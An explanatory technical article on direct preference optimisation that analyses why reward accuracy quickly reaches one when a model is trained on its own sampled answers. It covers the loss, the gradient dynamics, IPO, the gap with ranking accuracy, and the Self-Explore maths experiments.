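# Why reward accuracy quickly reaches one when a model is trained by DPO on its own answers

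## Training a model on preferences between its own answers

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between answers. Each training example contains a question, two answers and a label for which answer is better, and training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed the method as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers first train a separate model to predict people's preferences and then train the language model to score well according to that model. The online book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* traces DPO's popularity to Zephyr-β in October 2023, and also names Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 2 and 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models whose developers used DPO or a variant of it.

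The two answers can come from people, from other models, or from the model being trained. In the last case, researchers have seen reward accuracy, a standard training metric, rise to its maximum of one soon after training starts and stay there. This metric is much narrower than its name suggests.

### Pairs from a model's own samples

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the question and the tokens before it. This product quickly becomes tiny. An answer of a hundred tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about 0.00003. People therefore use the natural logarithm, which turns the product into a sum and gives this answer a log-probability of about -10.5. An answer is more likely the closer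 its log-probability is to zero, and a difference of 1 between two log-probabilities means that one answer is about 2.7 times as likely as the other. A long answer usually has a lower log-probability than a short one simply because its sum has more terms, so a low value doesn't mean that the answer is bad.

The model produces an answer by drawing one token after another at random according to these probabilities, so it can answer the same question differently each time. A self-generated pair consists of two such answers to one question, both sampled from the model in training or from an earlier version of it, with a label on the better one. In the original DPO method, Rafailov and colleagues sample two answers to each prompt from the model that training will start from, and people then say which they prefer. They add that in practice one would rather reuse a public collection of preferences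 than gather a new one, and the answers in such a collection may well come from another model.

Human labels are slow and expensive, so developers who sample many answers per question usually label them with a program. For mathematics, the program can compare each final answer with an answer key. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-EXPLORE*, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem and labelled them this way. The method checks only the final answer, but Hwang and colleagues argue that when the answer is a number, a correct one strongly indicates sound reasoning, because flawed reasoning could produce so many other numbers. They concede that this doesn't hold for true-or-false and multiple-choice questions, where bad reasoning often leads to the right option.

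Where no answer key exists, a separate model, called a reward model, can score the answers instead. Rafailov and colleagues did something similar with film reviews. They sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 review openings and scored them with a ready-made sentiment classifier. They then formed all six possible pairs per opening, 150,000 in total, and labeled the more positive continuation in each pair as the better one. The experiment aimed only for positive sentiment, so the classifier's scores were correct by definition. A reward model for helpfulness or good reasoning can be wrong, and its mistakes go into the labels.

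The remaining two methods need only the questions. One is to take a majority vote by sampling many answers, treating the most common final answer as if it were correct, and scoring the others lower. This works as long as the model gives the correct answer more often than any single wrong one; an error that the model makes consistently will become the preferred answer. The other method is to prompt the model to grade or compare its own answers. In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues still listed training on self-assigned labels as an open question.

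After labeling the answers, the developer pairs a better answer, called the chosen answer, with a worse one, called the rejected answer. Questions whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong yield no pairs. DPO receives only the order of the two answers, so a rejected answer with one arithmetic slip is labeled the same way as one that is gibberish.

### The loss and the implicit reward

DPO starts from an objective that it shares with the older reinforcement-learning methods. Suppose that some function r(x, y) gives the quality of answer y to question x. One wants a model π whose answers have high reward, but which does not stray too far from the reference model, the frozen copy of the model from which training begins:

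$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

The KL term measures how far the model's distribution over answers has moved from that of the reference model, and beta (β) sets the price of moving. This problem has a known exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

This solution multiplies the old probability of every answer by a factor that grows with its reward, then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities again sum to one. It is of little direct use, because computing Z(x) means summing over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues solved the equation for the reward, which gives β log(π\*/π_ref) + β log Z(x). They then substituted this expression into the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons in which the probability that a judge prefers one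 answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Z(x) is the same for both answers to a question, so it cancels, and a separate reward function is no longer necessary.

What survives is the implicit reward of an answer: beta times the log of the ratio between the trained model's probability of that answer and the reference model's. It is positive if training has made the answer likelier and negative if training has made it less likely. The margin m of a pair is the implicit reward of the chosen answer y_c minus that of the rejected answer y_r, and the DPO loss is

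$$L = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma(m)\right], \qquad m = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}$$

Here π_θ is the model in training, the expectation is an average over pairs, and σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(-m)) turns the margin into a number between zero and one. The loss falls as the margin grows, steeply while the margin is negative and more and more slowly once it is well above zero. With a larger beta, the loss flattens after a smaller change in the probabilities, which keeps the model closer to its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues used a beta of 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual page for DPO in the widely used training library TRL, also gives 0.1 as the default.

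Reward accuracy, which some papers call preference accuracy or win rate, is the share of pairs with a positive margin. Beta is a positive constant, so it scales every margin without changing its sign, and a given model has the same reward accuracy whatever value of beta is used. Reward accuracy is easy to mistake for ranking accuracy, which does not use the reference model and is the share of pairs in which the trained model gives the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one.

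### One pair, worked through

Take a single pair with beta at 0.1, and suppose that the reference model strongly favours the wrong answer.

| | Log-probability before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer | -20 | -19 | +1 |
| Rejected answer | -15 | -16 | -1 |

The implicit reward is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for the chosen answer and 0.1 × (-1) = -0.1 for the rejected one, so the margin m is 0.2. The loss on this pair has fallen modestly, from log 2 (0.693) to 0.598. DPO weights each pair's gradient by σ(-m), which has fallen only from 0.50 to 0.45, so training keeps pushing the pair in the same direction with nine-tenths of the initial weight.

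The pair already counts as correct for reward accuracy because its margin is positive. However, the rejected answer's log-probability is still 3 higher than the chosen answer's, which makes it about 20 times as likely, down from about 148 times before training. The model has moved in the right direction, but between these two answers it would still nearly always produce the rejected one.

For the model to also rank the answers correctly, training has to make up the rejected answer's entire lead under the reference model, which is 5 in log-probability. The margin therefore has to exceed 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, where the loss is about 0.474. This threshold varies between pairs and is below zero for pairs that the reference model already ranks correctly. If the labels in the table's first column of numbers were swapped, the chosen answer would start at -15 and the rejected one at -20. If training then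 moved them to -16 and -19, the margin would be -0.2 and reward accuracy would count the pair as a failure, although the chosen answer would still be 20 times more likely. The two measures can thus differ in either direction, and the gap can be wide on real preference data.

The margin can be positive even when the chosen answer becomes less likely. If the chosen answer's log-probability drops from -20 to -25 while the rejected answer's drops from -15 to -40, the margin is 2.0. According to Hugging Face, DPO typically widens the margin more by suppressing rejected answers than by promoting chosen ones. When both answers become less likely, the probability they lose goes to other answers, about which the pair contains no information.

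The size of a positive margin does not affect reward accuracy either. In a Hugging Face forum thread, *DPO - Metric Interpretation*, a user asked how to read a run in which the average implicit reward had reached 15 for chosen answers and -35 for rejected ones. The average margin was 50, which at a beta of 0.1 means that the ratio between the two answers' probabilities had shifted by a factor of e^500. A pair with that margin adds the same amount to reward accuracy as the pair in the table.

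### How a training library records the figure

Before the first update, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so every implicit reward and every margin is zero. Reward accuracy then depends only on how ties are counted. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* defines it as the proportion of examples in which the chosen answer's implicit reward is "higher than" the rejected answer's, and an earlier version uses ">". Under either definition a tie counts as wrong, so reward accuracy starts at zero.

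This matters for anyone who treats one half as chance level. If the first updates shift all the probabilities slightly and without regard to quality, about half of the margins will become positive and half negative. Reward accuracy will then rise from zero to about one half, although the model has learnt nothing about which answers are better. If ties counted as correct, accuracy would instead fall from one to about one half. The exact tie is also easily broken. By default, TRL switches off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, in both models. With dropout on, the two models would differ at random from the outset and the curve would start near one half. Small rounding differences between the two calculations could have a similar effect.

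By default, TRL logs every ten steps and skips the first, so the curve omits that starting point and begins after several updates. Hugging Face describes the logged loss as an average over the logging interval but does not describe the accuracy that way. If a logged accuracy came from a single batch of eight pairs, the default size per device, a model with a true accuracy of 90 per cent would show a perfect score about 43 per cent of the time. A single logged value of one is therefore weak evidence of saturation, which should mean that reward accuracy reaches a value near one and stays there.

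Reward accuracy also depends on which pairs it is measured on. The code that Rafailov and colleagues published computes the loss and the implicit rewards for a batch in a single function, so the rewards come from the model before it has learnt from that batch. During the first pass through the data, training accuracy is therefore measured on pairs the model has not yet trained on, though it may have trained on other pairs with the same questions. From the second pass onwards, it is measured on pairs the model has already trained on, and TRL makes three passes by default. TRL can also compute reward accuracy on a separate set of pairs, but only if the user turns this evaluation on. It does not log ranking accuracy. It logs the average log-probabilities of chosen and rejected answers, but one cannot work out from these averages how many individual pairs are in the right order.

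### The question that Self-Explore raised

Hwang and colleagues trained models on the models' own solutions to mathematics problems and reported in an appendix that reward accuracy quickly converged to one. They interpreted this as "a potential reward exploitation" that might limit the model's ability to generalise. Reward exploitation here means raising the training measure without improving what it stands for. For instance, if correct solutions happened to be shorter than incorrect ones, a model could obtain positive margins on most pairs just by making long answers less likely, without getting better at mathematics.

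Hwang and colleagues found the curve suspicious partly because, they write, the chosen answer's win rate was around 60–70% in the original DPO work. Rafailov and colleagues do report a win rate of about 61% for summaries, but it measures how often GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred a new summary from the trained model to one written by a person. That rate need not approach one, however well the model fits its training pairs. If Hwang and colleagues meant this kind of win rate, it gives no baseline for how fast reward accuracy should rise.

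The hypothesis is that fast saturation shows reward exploitation and that it limits generalisation. Either part could be true without the other. A model might raise its margins through answer length and still solve new problems better than before. It might also learn a real difference between good and bad solutions to its training problems but fail to apply it to other kinds of problems.

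## Why reward accuracy can reach one within a few steps

Reward accuracy depends only on the sign of each margin, and every margin is zero when training starts. A pair therefore counts as correct as soon as training makes its margin positive, however slightly. How many margins become positive together depends on what the pairs have in common.

### The first update

Let d_i be the log-probability of pair i's chosen answer minus that of its rejected answer under the model being trained. Let g_i be the gradient of d_i, the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises d_i fastest. Rafailov and colleagues show that the gradient of the DPO loss is -β times the average of the g_i, each weighted by σ(-m_i). Before the first step all margins are zero, so every weight is one half.

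Gradient descent with step size η then moves the parameters by ηβ/2 times the plain average of the g_i. For any pair j, whether or not it is in the training set, the resulting change in d_j is roughly the product of this movement with g_j. The margin is β times the change in d_j, so

$$m_j \;\approx\; \frac{\eta\beta^2}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i\cdot g_j$$

The product g_i·g_j is positive if training on pair i also raises the margin of pair j, negative if it lowers that margin, and zero if the two gradients are at right angles. The factor in front is the same for all pairs and does not affect the sign. After one small step, reward accuracy is therefore the share of pairs whose gradient lies within 90 degrees of the average gradient. A low learning rate shrinks the margins but does not change this share. If every pair had a margin of 0.02, reward accuracy would be one, but the loss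 would have fallen only from 0.693 to 0.683.

The formula holds for a small step of plain gradient descent on all pairs at once. Most runs use small batches and the Adam optimiser, which rescales the step for each parameter, so the exact condition differs. Training on one pair still changes the margins of others.

Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, observed this carry-over directly. After they trained a model for one step on a single pair, the chosen answer became more likely, the rejected one became less likely, and unrelated answers hardly changed. An answer similar in meaning to the chosen one also became noticeably more likely, although it was not in the data. When they took one step on a whole set of pairs, many of the chosen answers became less likely, which they attribute partly to the same carry-over.

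### A shared cue and memorising

Each gradient g_i has a part c shared by all pairs and a part u_i specific to pair i. If chosen answers are nearly always shorter than rejected ones, c includes the direction that makes long answers less likely. The part u_i reflects details of pair i, such as its numbers and phrases.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose c has length 1, every u_i has length 10, and all these vectors are at right angles to each other. The product g_i·g_j is then 1 for two different pairs and 101 for a pair with itself. The common part c makes up less than 1 per cent of each gradient's squared length. The table gives the average product on which the sign of the margin depends.

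| | 4 training pairs | 1,000 training pairs |
|---|---|---|
| With a common part: training pair | 26 | 1.1 |
| With a common part: held-out pair | 1 | 1 |
| Without a common part: training pair | 25 | 0.1 |
| Without a common part: held-out pair | 0 | 0 |

After a single step, the training pairs all have positive margins, so their reward accuracy is one whether the model learns a shared cue or memorises each pair. Learning a shared cue also makes the margins of held-out pairs positive, because they contain the same cue. Memorising doesn't change the held-out margins, because it works through u_i, which is unique to each pair.

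Kim and colleagues prove a theorem that treats the probability of each answer as separately adjustable, which amounts to pure memorising. One step makes an answer more likely if it wins more of its comparisons than the model predicts. At the start the model gives each answer a one-half chance of winning any comparison, so an answer that always wins becomes more likely and one that always loses becomes less likely. Answers absent from the data do not change. If no answer is chosen in one pair and rejected in another, all training margins turn positive and all margins between absent answers stay at zero.

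The number of training pairs, n, also matters, because a pair's own part contributes 100/n to its average product, while the common part contributes 1 at any size. In practice, the own parts of different pairs are never exactly at right angles. Suppose that their products are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 5. With 1,000 training pairs, these accidental overlaps add about 0.16 in either direction, which is more than the 0.1 that comes from memorising. One full step would then give a positive margin to only about 74 per cent of the training pairs without a common part, but to practically all of them with one.

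With the same invented numbers and batches of eight, reward accuracy on pairs the model has not yet trained on would be about 71 per cent after one batch, 95 per cent after eight and 99 per cent after twenty. It rises because the common part adds up from batch to batch while the accidental overlaps partly cancel. A cue that is almost invisible in any single pair can therefore bring reward accuracy close to one within a few dozen steps.

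However, a single cue can bring reward accuracy close to one only if it holds in nearly every pair. If chosen answers are shorter in 80 per cent of pairs, length alone gives a reward accuracy of 80 per cent, because the update that makes the margin positive in those pairs makes it negative in the rest. To get close to one, the model then needs other cues that cover the exceptions, or it has to memorise some pairs as well.

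Because the update averages over pairs, it also depends on how often each kind of pair occurs. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) contains an example with three possible answers and a model with one parameter. With some mixtures of pairs, DPO reversed part of the preference order and lowered the average reward. When each of the three comparisons appeared ten times, DPO raised the average reward.

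Testing on held-out pairs made by the same procedure therefore detects memorising but not reliance on a shared cue. The algebra also does not distinguish a good cue from a bad one. If correct solutions are both better reasoned and shorter, c contains both differences, and a held-out pair in which the correct solution is again shorter cannot show which one the model uses. Separating them requires pairs in which they conflict, such as a long correct solution and a short wrong one. Researchers can also plant a cue, for instance by having different models write the chosen and the rejected answers.

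### What the timing of saturation shows

When a trainer computes accuracy on each batch before learning from it, the pairs scored during the first pass over the data are new to the model. If accuracy reaches one during that pass, the model must have learned something from earlier pairs that carries over to new ones, rather than memorised the pairs being scored. Memorising would instead make accuracy jump at the start of the second pass.

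This distinction is harder to draw when several pairs share a question. Suppose a maths problem has the answer 42 and yields ten pairs. Training on one of them makes solutions that end in 42 more likely, so the other nine may have positive margins before the model trains on them. The model has then memorised the answer to one problem, which doesn't help it with any other. In the earlier illustration, suppose 20 of the 100 units of squared length in each pair's own part were common to all pairs on the same question. An earlier pair on that question would then affect the margin 21 times as much as an earlier pair on a different one. Holding out random pairs would not reveal this, because most of their questions would also occur in training, so the developer has to hold out whole questions.

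With one pair per question, reward accuracy in the first pass measures how well the model separates good from bad answers it has not yet trained on. For maths solutions labelled by an answer key, a value near one after a few steps would mean that the model can already distinguish almost all of its wrong solutions from correct ones. This would be remarkable if it depended on detecting the errors, since the model had just made them, but not if it depended on a difference in length or format. Such early saturation is therefore a good reason to suspect a superficial cue, though not proof of one. Some wrong solutions are easy to detect because they break off halfway or repeat themselves, and learning to avoid them is useful.

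### A proof that DPO amplifies spurious features

A spurious feature is a shared cue that goes with the preferred answers in the training data but has no stable connection to quality. In *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) claim to prove that DPO amplifies such features. They study language models that recommend items such as films and books, where popularity can be the cue. After DPO, their model recommended popular items more often than before and rarely chosen ones less often.

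For the proof, they assume that an answer's log-probability is a weighted sum of features, one of which is spurious and has weight w_E. They argue that every step of DPO increases w_E if this feature is on average stronger in chosen than in rejected answers. They then treat the average gradient as constant, so in their model w_E grows in proportion to the number of steps.

The argument is sound for the first step, and it is a special case of the shared-cue route, but it has a gap for later steps. Zhao and colleagues infer that a weighted average is positive because all the weights σ(-m) are positive and the unweighted average is positive. This inference is valid when all pairs have the same weight, as they do at the start, but not in general. Suppose that the feature is one unit higher in the chosen answer in 80 per cent of pairs and one unit higher in the rejected answer in the rest, and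 that training has reached margins of 2.2 on the first group and -2.2 on the second. The weights are then about 0.1 and 0.9, and the weighted average is about 0.8 × 0.1 - 0.2 × 0.9 = -0.1, so the next step reduces w_E. If the model could use only this feature, w_E would stop growing when the first group's margin reached log 4, or about 1.39, because the two groups' contributions would then cancel. When every pair contains the cue, there is no opposing group and w_E keeps growing.

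Zhao and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the model's error when the feature is distributed differently in new data. The bound rises with the size of w_E, but a higher upper bound doesn't show that the error is actually larger. The proof also doesn't depend on the feature being spurious. It applies equally to a feature that reflects real quality, so it cannot show that DPO favours bad cues over good ones.

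### Why accuracy on human labels levels off lower

People disagree about which of two answers is better, and no model can match labels that contradict each other. In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) derive the resulting ceiling on reward accuracy, measured over the whole population of pairs and judges with half credit for ties. They call this measure contextual preference accuracy. If a share p of judges prefers one answer of a pair to the other, a model does best by siding with the majority, so the ceiling is the larger of p and 1 - p, averaged over all pairs. If judges were unanimous on half of the pairs and split 60 to 40 on the rest, the ceiling would be 80 per cent. Careless labelling mistakes lower it in the same way.

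This ceiling applies to labels that the model has not trained on. Most datasets have only one label per pair, so the training set rarely contains contradictory labels, and a model can memorise the wrong labels along with the right ones. Over several passes, this memorising can raise training accuracy on human labels above the ceiling.

Noise also weakens the common part of the gradients. If 20 per cent of labels are flipped at random, the average gradient keeps its direction but shrinks to 60 per cent of its length, because each flipped pair cancels a correct one. The accidental overlaps do not shrink with it, so accuracy rises more slowly. Systematic errors are worse because they also bias the direction that DPO learns, as happens in the simulations in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) when flips depend on a feature unrelated to the true preference. For self-generated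 pairs, an answer checker that rejects correct results written as fractions would have this effect, because it would make number format a shared cue. Reward accuracy could still reach one, since the checker's mistakes are consistent.

Circular preferences also limit reward accuracy. A margin is a difference between two implicit rewards, so for three answers to the same question, the margins of A over B, B over C and C over A always add up to zero and can't all be positive. If A is labelled better than B, B better than C and C better than A, reward accuracy on these three pairs cannot exceed two thirds, however large the model is. Wills and colleagues measure how badly DPO must fit people's actual preferences by how far the same sum, computed from those preferences, is from zero. An answer key or a reward model gives each answer a single score, so its labels never form a circle, but a model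 that judges answers two at a time can produce circular labels.

Pairs labelled by an answer key contain no disagreements or cyclic preferences, so reward accuracy on them can reach one. This doesn't explain why a model gets there quickly. The model still needs either a cue that carries over from one pair to another or enough training steps to memorise the pairs.

### Margins without a limit, and IPO

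When labels never conflict, the DPO loss also sets no upper limit on the margin. If a share p of judges prefers the chosen answer, the loss is lowest at a margin of log(p/(1 - p)), which is about 1.1 for 75 per cent agreement and 4.6 for 99 per cent. At 100 per cent this margin is infinite, so a larger margin always lowers the loss.

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that beta, which is supposed to keep the model close to the reference model, can fail to do so. In their simplest example, everyone prefers the first of two possible answers, and the DPO optimum gives the second a probability of zero for any value of beta. A larger beta reduces how far the log-probabilities have to move to reach a given margin, but it doesn't change the end point if the best margin is infinite. The same can happen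 when people disagree. If 80 per cent of people prefer an answer and the developer asks only one person, the data still show unanimous agreement.

The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has the same problem in theory. Azar and colleagues suggest that it is more robust in practice because developers train and regularise a separate reward model, which never reaches the infinite rewards that would fit the data best.

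Their proposed alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the logistic loss with a squared distance from a finite target. In the notation used here, with beta for the constant that they call tau, the loss is

$$L_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{m}{\beta} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

IPO sets a target of 1/(2β) for m/β, the change in the log-ratio between the two answers, so the target for the margin m is one half whatever the value of beta. Raising the margin above one half increases the loss, so training reduces it again. Beta again controls how far the model moves. In the example with two answers, if the reference model gives each a probability of 50 per cent, the IPO optimum gives the preferred answer 62 per cent at a beta of 1 and 99.3 per cent at a beta of 0.1.

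Azar and colleagues tested this on toy problems with three or four possible answers and no language model. In one, they compared each pair of three answers once, got a consistent ranking, and trained for 18,000 steps. DPO moved all the probability to the winning answer at every value of beta they tried, while IPO stayed close to the reference model when beta was large. This confirms the algebra, but it doesn't show how large the margin grows when a language model is trained for only a few passes over the data, as in an ordinary run.

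IPO does not prevent early saturation either. At a margin of zero, the slope of its loss is the same for every pair, so the first full step points in the same direction as DPO's and, if small, gives each margin the same sign as DPO's would. IPO limits the size of margins, but reward accuracy depends only on their sign. IPO's finite target margin also does not necessarily protect a model's other abilities. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) reports that both DPO and IPO, after training on human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, lowered scores on two mathematics tests and a test of common sense. The paper proposes a competing method, which preserved scores in the same comparison.

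### Why DPO rarely reverses a ranking

Even a large positive margin may leave the model more likely to give the rejected answer. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured how often four public models were more likely to give the preferred answer, and compared this ranking accuracy with what each model would have achieved if training had fitted the preferences perfectly. To calculate the perfect-fit figure, they multiplied the reference model's ratio between the two answers' probabilities by (p/(1 - p))^(1/β). With 75 per cent agreement (p = 0.75) and a β of 0.1, this factor is about 59,000, enough to overturn most of the reference model's rankings.

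For Zephyr-7B-DPO, the median ideal ranking accuracy over a range of betas was 99 per cent, while the actual accuracy was 42 per cent. Dividing each log-probability by the answer's length, to remove the penalty on long answers, gave 98 and 54 per cent. Across the four models, with and without this adjustment, the gap ranged from 19 to 59 percentage points. The ideal accuracy is what a model would reach if trained perfectly on the preferences used for the test. Public models may have trained on other preferences, so part of the gap could come from different training data.

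A second experiment removes that doubt. Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on a public set of human preferences and tracked how the models ranked the training pairs themselves. They report that when Pythia 2.8B's validation loss was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10 per cent of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Meanwhile the margins kept growing, mostly on pairs already in the right order. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the validation loss had begun to rise.

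The chosen answer becomes more probable than the rejected one only when the margin exceeds βc, the threshold from the worked example in the previous section. Here c is the rejected answer's lead in log-probability under the reference model. Chen and colleagues express this threshold as a limit on the loss, -log σ(βc). Length alone can make c large. At an average probability of 0.9 per token, an answer with 200 extra tokens has a log-probability about 21 lower. If that is the chosen answer and β is 0.1, the pair's loss has to fall below 0.116, whereas any loss below 0.693 is enough for reward accuracy. As the margin grows, the pair's weight in the gradient also declines, from 0.5 at the start to 0.11 at this threshold.

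These results date from 2024 and come from models that are small by current standards, with pairs the models had not written. But the threshold follows from the loss, so it applies to any model and any pairs. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) adds that the wrong order can be the correct solution of the original objective, which also rewards closeness to the reference model. Suppose the rejected answer leads by 5 in log-probability under the reference model, beta is 0.1 and the chosen answer's true reward is higher by 0.3. The optimum closes 3 of the 5 units and leaves the rejected answer ahead, whereas the DPO loss on a single labelled pair keeps falling beyond that point. Such cases don't explain the gaps that Chen and colleagues found, because their ideal figures already allow for them.

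A better ranking doesn't guarantee better answers either. Chen and colleagues also tracked how often GPT-4 preferred the answers of Pythia 2.8B during training. This win rate rose with ranking accuracy while the model was close to its starting point, then fell while ranking accuracy kept rising. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) constructs an example with self-generated pairs that shows how a model can rank answers correctly and still give bad ones. The reference model produces only answers A and B, and A is better. A third answer, C, is much worse than both, but no pair contains it because the model never produces it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training changes the probabilities of A and B from 60 and 40 per cent to 9 and 1 per cent, and that C receives the remaining 90 per cent. The ratio of A to B has risen from 1.5 to 9, so the margin is positive and both reward accuracy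 and ranking accuracy are one, although the model now usually gives the worst answer.

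## Self-generated maths solutions: the Self-Explore experiments

The suspicion that early saturation is a bad sign comes from experiments on mathematics problems. Hwang and colleagues studied whether a language model can improve at maths by learning from its own attempts, without costly solutions from people or a stronger model. They used three base models with about 7 billion parameters each (Mistral-7B, Llemma-7B and DeepSeek-Math) and two problem sets. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, with 7,473 for training and 1,319 for testing. MATH contains more advanced problems, with 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing.

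### From a hundred samples to eight pairs

Hwang and colleagues first trained each base model for two passes on the human-written solutions that come with the training problems. The resulting generator wrote the 100 solutions to each training question. After removing duplicates and labelling the rest with the answer key, they trained the original base model for one pass on the generator's correct solutions. DPO started from this second model and used it as the reference model. The generator and the model trained by DPO therefore share a base model and training questions, but the generator is not an earlier version of that model.

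For whole-solution pairs, Self-Explore matched each correct solution with the wrong solution at the greatest edit distance, the one that needs the most insertions, deletions and substitutions to become the correct one. It used each solution only once and allowed at most eight pairs per question, because early tests suggested that questions with about as many right as wrong solutions would otherwise supply too much of the data. Only the Mistral set for GSM8K had no cap. DeepSeek-Math had 38,872 pairs for GSM8K and 39,769 for MATH. At 32 pairs per update, one pass over either set takes about 1,200 updates, and training ran for three passes.

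Some questions yielded no pairs because the models often made too few mistakes on GSM8K and too many on MATH. In 100 attempts at each question, DeepSeek-Math's generator found no correct solution to 17.6 per cent of the MATH training questions, so DPO never trained on those.

### Penalising only the first wrong step

DPO on a whole wrong solution lowers the probability of every token in it, including the correct steps before the error and any sound reasoning after it. In one GSM8K example from Hwang and colleagues, the mistake is a single step that adds 0.04 instead of subtracting it. They wanted to penalise only that step and used the model itself to find it.

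The reference model writes four continuations from each step of a wrong solution. The first step from which none of the four reaches the correct answer is called the "first pit". This step becomes the rejected answer, and the prompt is the question plus all the steps before the pit. The chosen answer is a complete continuation that starts just before the pit and reaches the correct answer. If the pit is the solution's first step, the chosen answer is the original correct solution. If no step qualifies as a pit, the pair is discarded.

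A pit can be a valid step that the model seldom manages to build on, rather than an error. If the model succeeds from a step one time in five, all four continuations will still fail about 41 per cent of the time. Searches with 8, 16 or 32 continuations moved the pit later in the solution but did not improve Mistral's test accuracy. Hwang and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid such risky steps even when they are valid.

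### The same saturation, different test scores

With DeepSeek-Math, reward accuracy quickly reached one on both datasets and with both kinds of pair, but test accuracy, the percentage of test problems solved, varied. The last two rows of the table show variants that Hwang and colleagues tried to find out which part of the step-level design mattered.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | GSM8K | MATH |
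|---|---|---|---|
| Whole correct solution | Whole wrong solution | 74.83 | 34.92 |
| Correct continuation | First wrong step | 78.47 | 37.68 |
| First correct step only | First wrong step | 75.74 | 35.76 |
| Correct continuation | First wrong step and all later steps | 75.89 | 36.82 |

The step-level run solved 48 more GSM8K problems and 138 more MATH problems than the whole-solution run. Gaps this large are unlikely to come from the choice of test problems alone, although repeated training runs would make the comparison firmer. Reward accuracy alone gave no reason to prefer either run. It reached one in both runs, but it was measured on each run's own training pairs, so the equal values do not mean that the models passed the same test.

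The whole-solution run on MATH is the strongest evidence for the view that saturated reward accuracy doesn't reflect useful learning. The model learnt to give nearly every training pair a positive margin, but its test accuracy rose only from 34.82 to 34.92 per cent, or five more problems out of 5,000. Step-level training raised the same starting model to 37.68 per cent. But on GSM8K, the model learnt something useful even from whole-solution DPO. GPT-4 graded solutions to 100 test questions on a five-point scale, and the average for logical correctness was 3.86 for the model trained only on correct solutions, 4.15 after whole-solution DPO and 4.28 after step-level DPO.

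Hwang and colleagues suspect that labels for whole solutions give a weaker signal, which might lead to reward exploitation or penalise correct steps. The table gives some support to a version of the second idea. Penalising the later steps along with the first wrong one lowered the score by 2.6 points on GSM8K and 0.9 on MATH. Reward exploitation isn't needed to explain that loss, because a model that learns to avoid useful steps is doing what it was trained to do.

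### Fewer distinct solutions and answers

Hwang and colleagues then examined how preference training had changed the spread of DeepSeek-Math's solutions. They sampled 100 solutions to every test problem and measured accuracy in three ways. The first is the share of all samples that are correct. The second, majority vote, checks only the most common final answer among k samples. The third, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k samples is correct, so it measures how often the model can solve a problem given repeated attempts and someone to pick out the right result.

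Training can move these figures in different directions. In a hypothetical example with two problems and invented success rates, the wrong answers to problem A are scattered, while one wrong answer dominates on problem B.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a correct sample, problem A | 50% | 90% |
| Chance of a correct sample, problem B | 2% | 0% |
| Average accuracy | 26% | 45% |
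| Majority vote over many samples | 50% | 50% |
| Pass@100 | 93% | 50% |

A single answer is now much more likely to be right, but the model can no longer solve problem B by chance over many attempts.

The DeepSeek-Math results partly follow this pattern. On GSM8K, the preference-trained models were ahead when k was small. As k grew, the models without preference training caught up on majority vote and matched or overtook them on pass@k. On MATH, the model trained only on correct solutions overtook the step-level model on majority vote from k = 6, and the one trained on human solutions did so from k = 15. Hwang and colleagues sorted the 100 samples by probability and counted from the top, so a vote at k = 6 is among the six most probable solutions rather than six random ones.

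They also measured diversity directly by turning each solution into a vector with BERT, a language model that gives similar texts nearby vectors, and averaging the distances between solutions to the same problem. The average distance was smaller after either kind of DPO. The model trained on human solutions produced the most distinct final answers, followed by the model trained on its own correct solutions, then the whole-solution DPO model, and then the step-level DPO model.

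Some of this narrowing is improvement, because a maths problem has one correct answer and a model that always finds it gives only one distinct answer. The most accurate model in this comparison also gave the fewest distinct answers, so a low count by itself is a poor warning sign. Improvement is a weaker explanation for the narrowing under whole-solution DPO on MATH, where accuracy over all 100 samples was 33.7 per cent, against 33.6 per cent for the model trained only on correct solutions. The answers had become more alike without becoming more accurate on average. The lower pass@k is also a real loss, because getting better at problems the model can already solve does not lower pass@k.

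### A confined space of solutions

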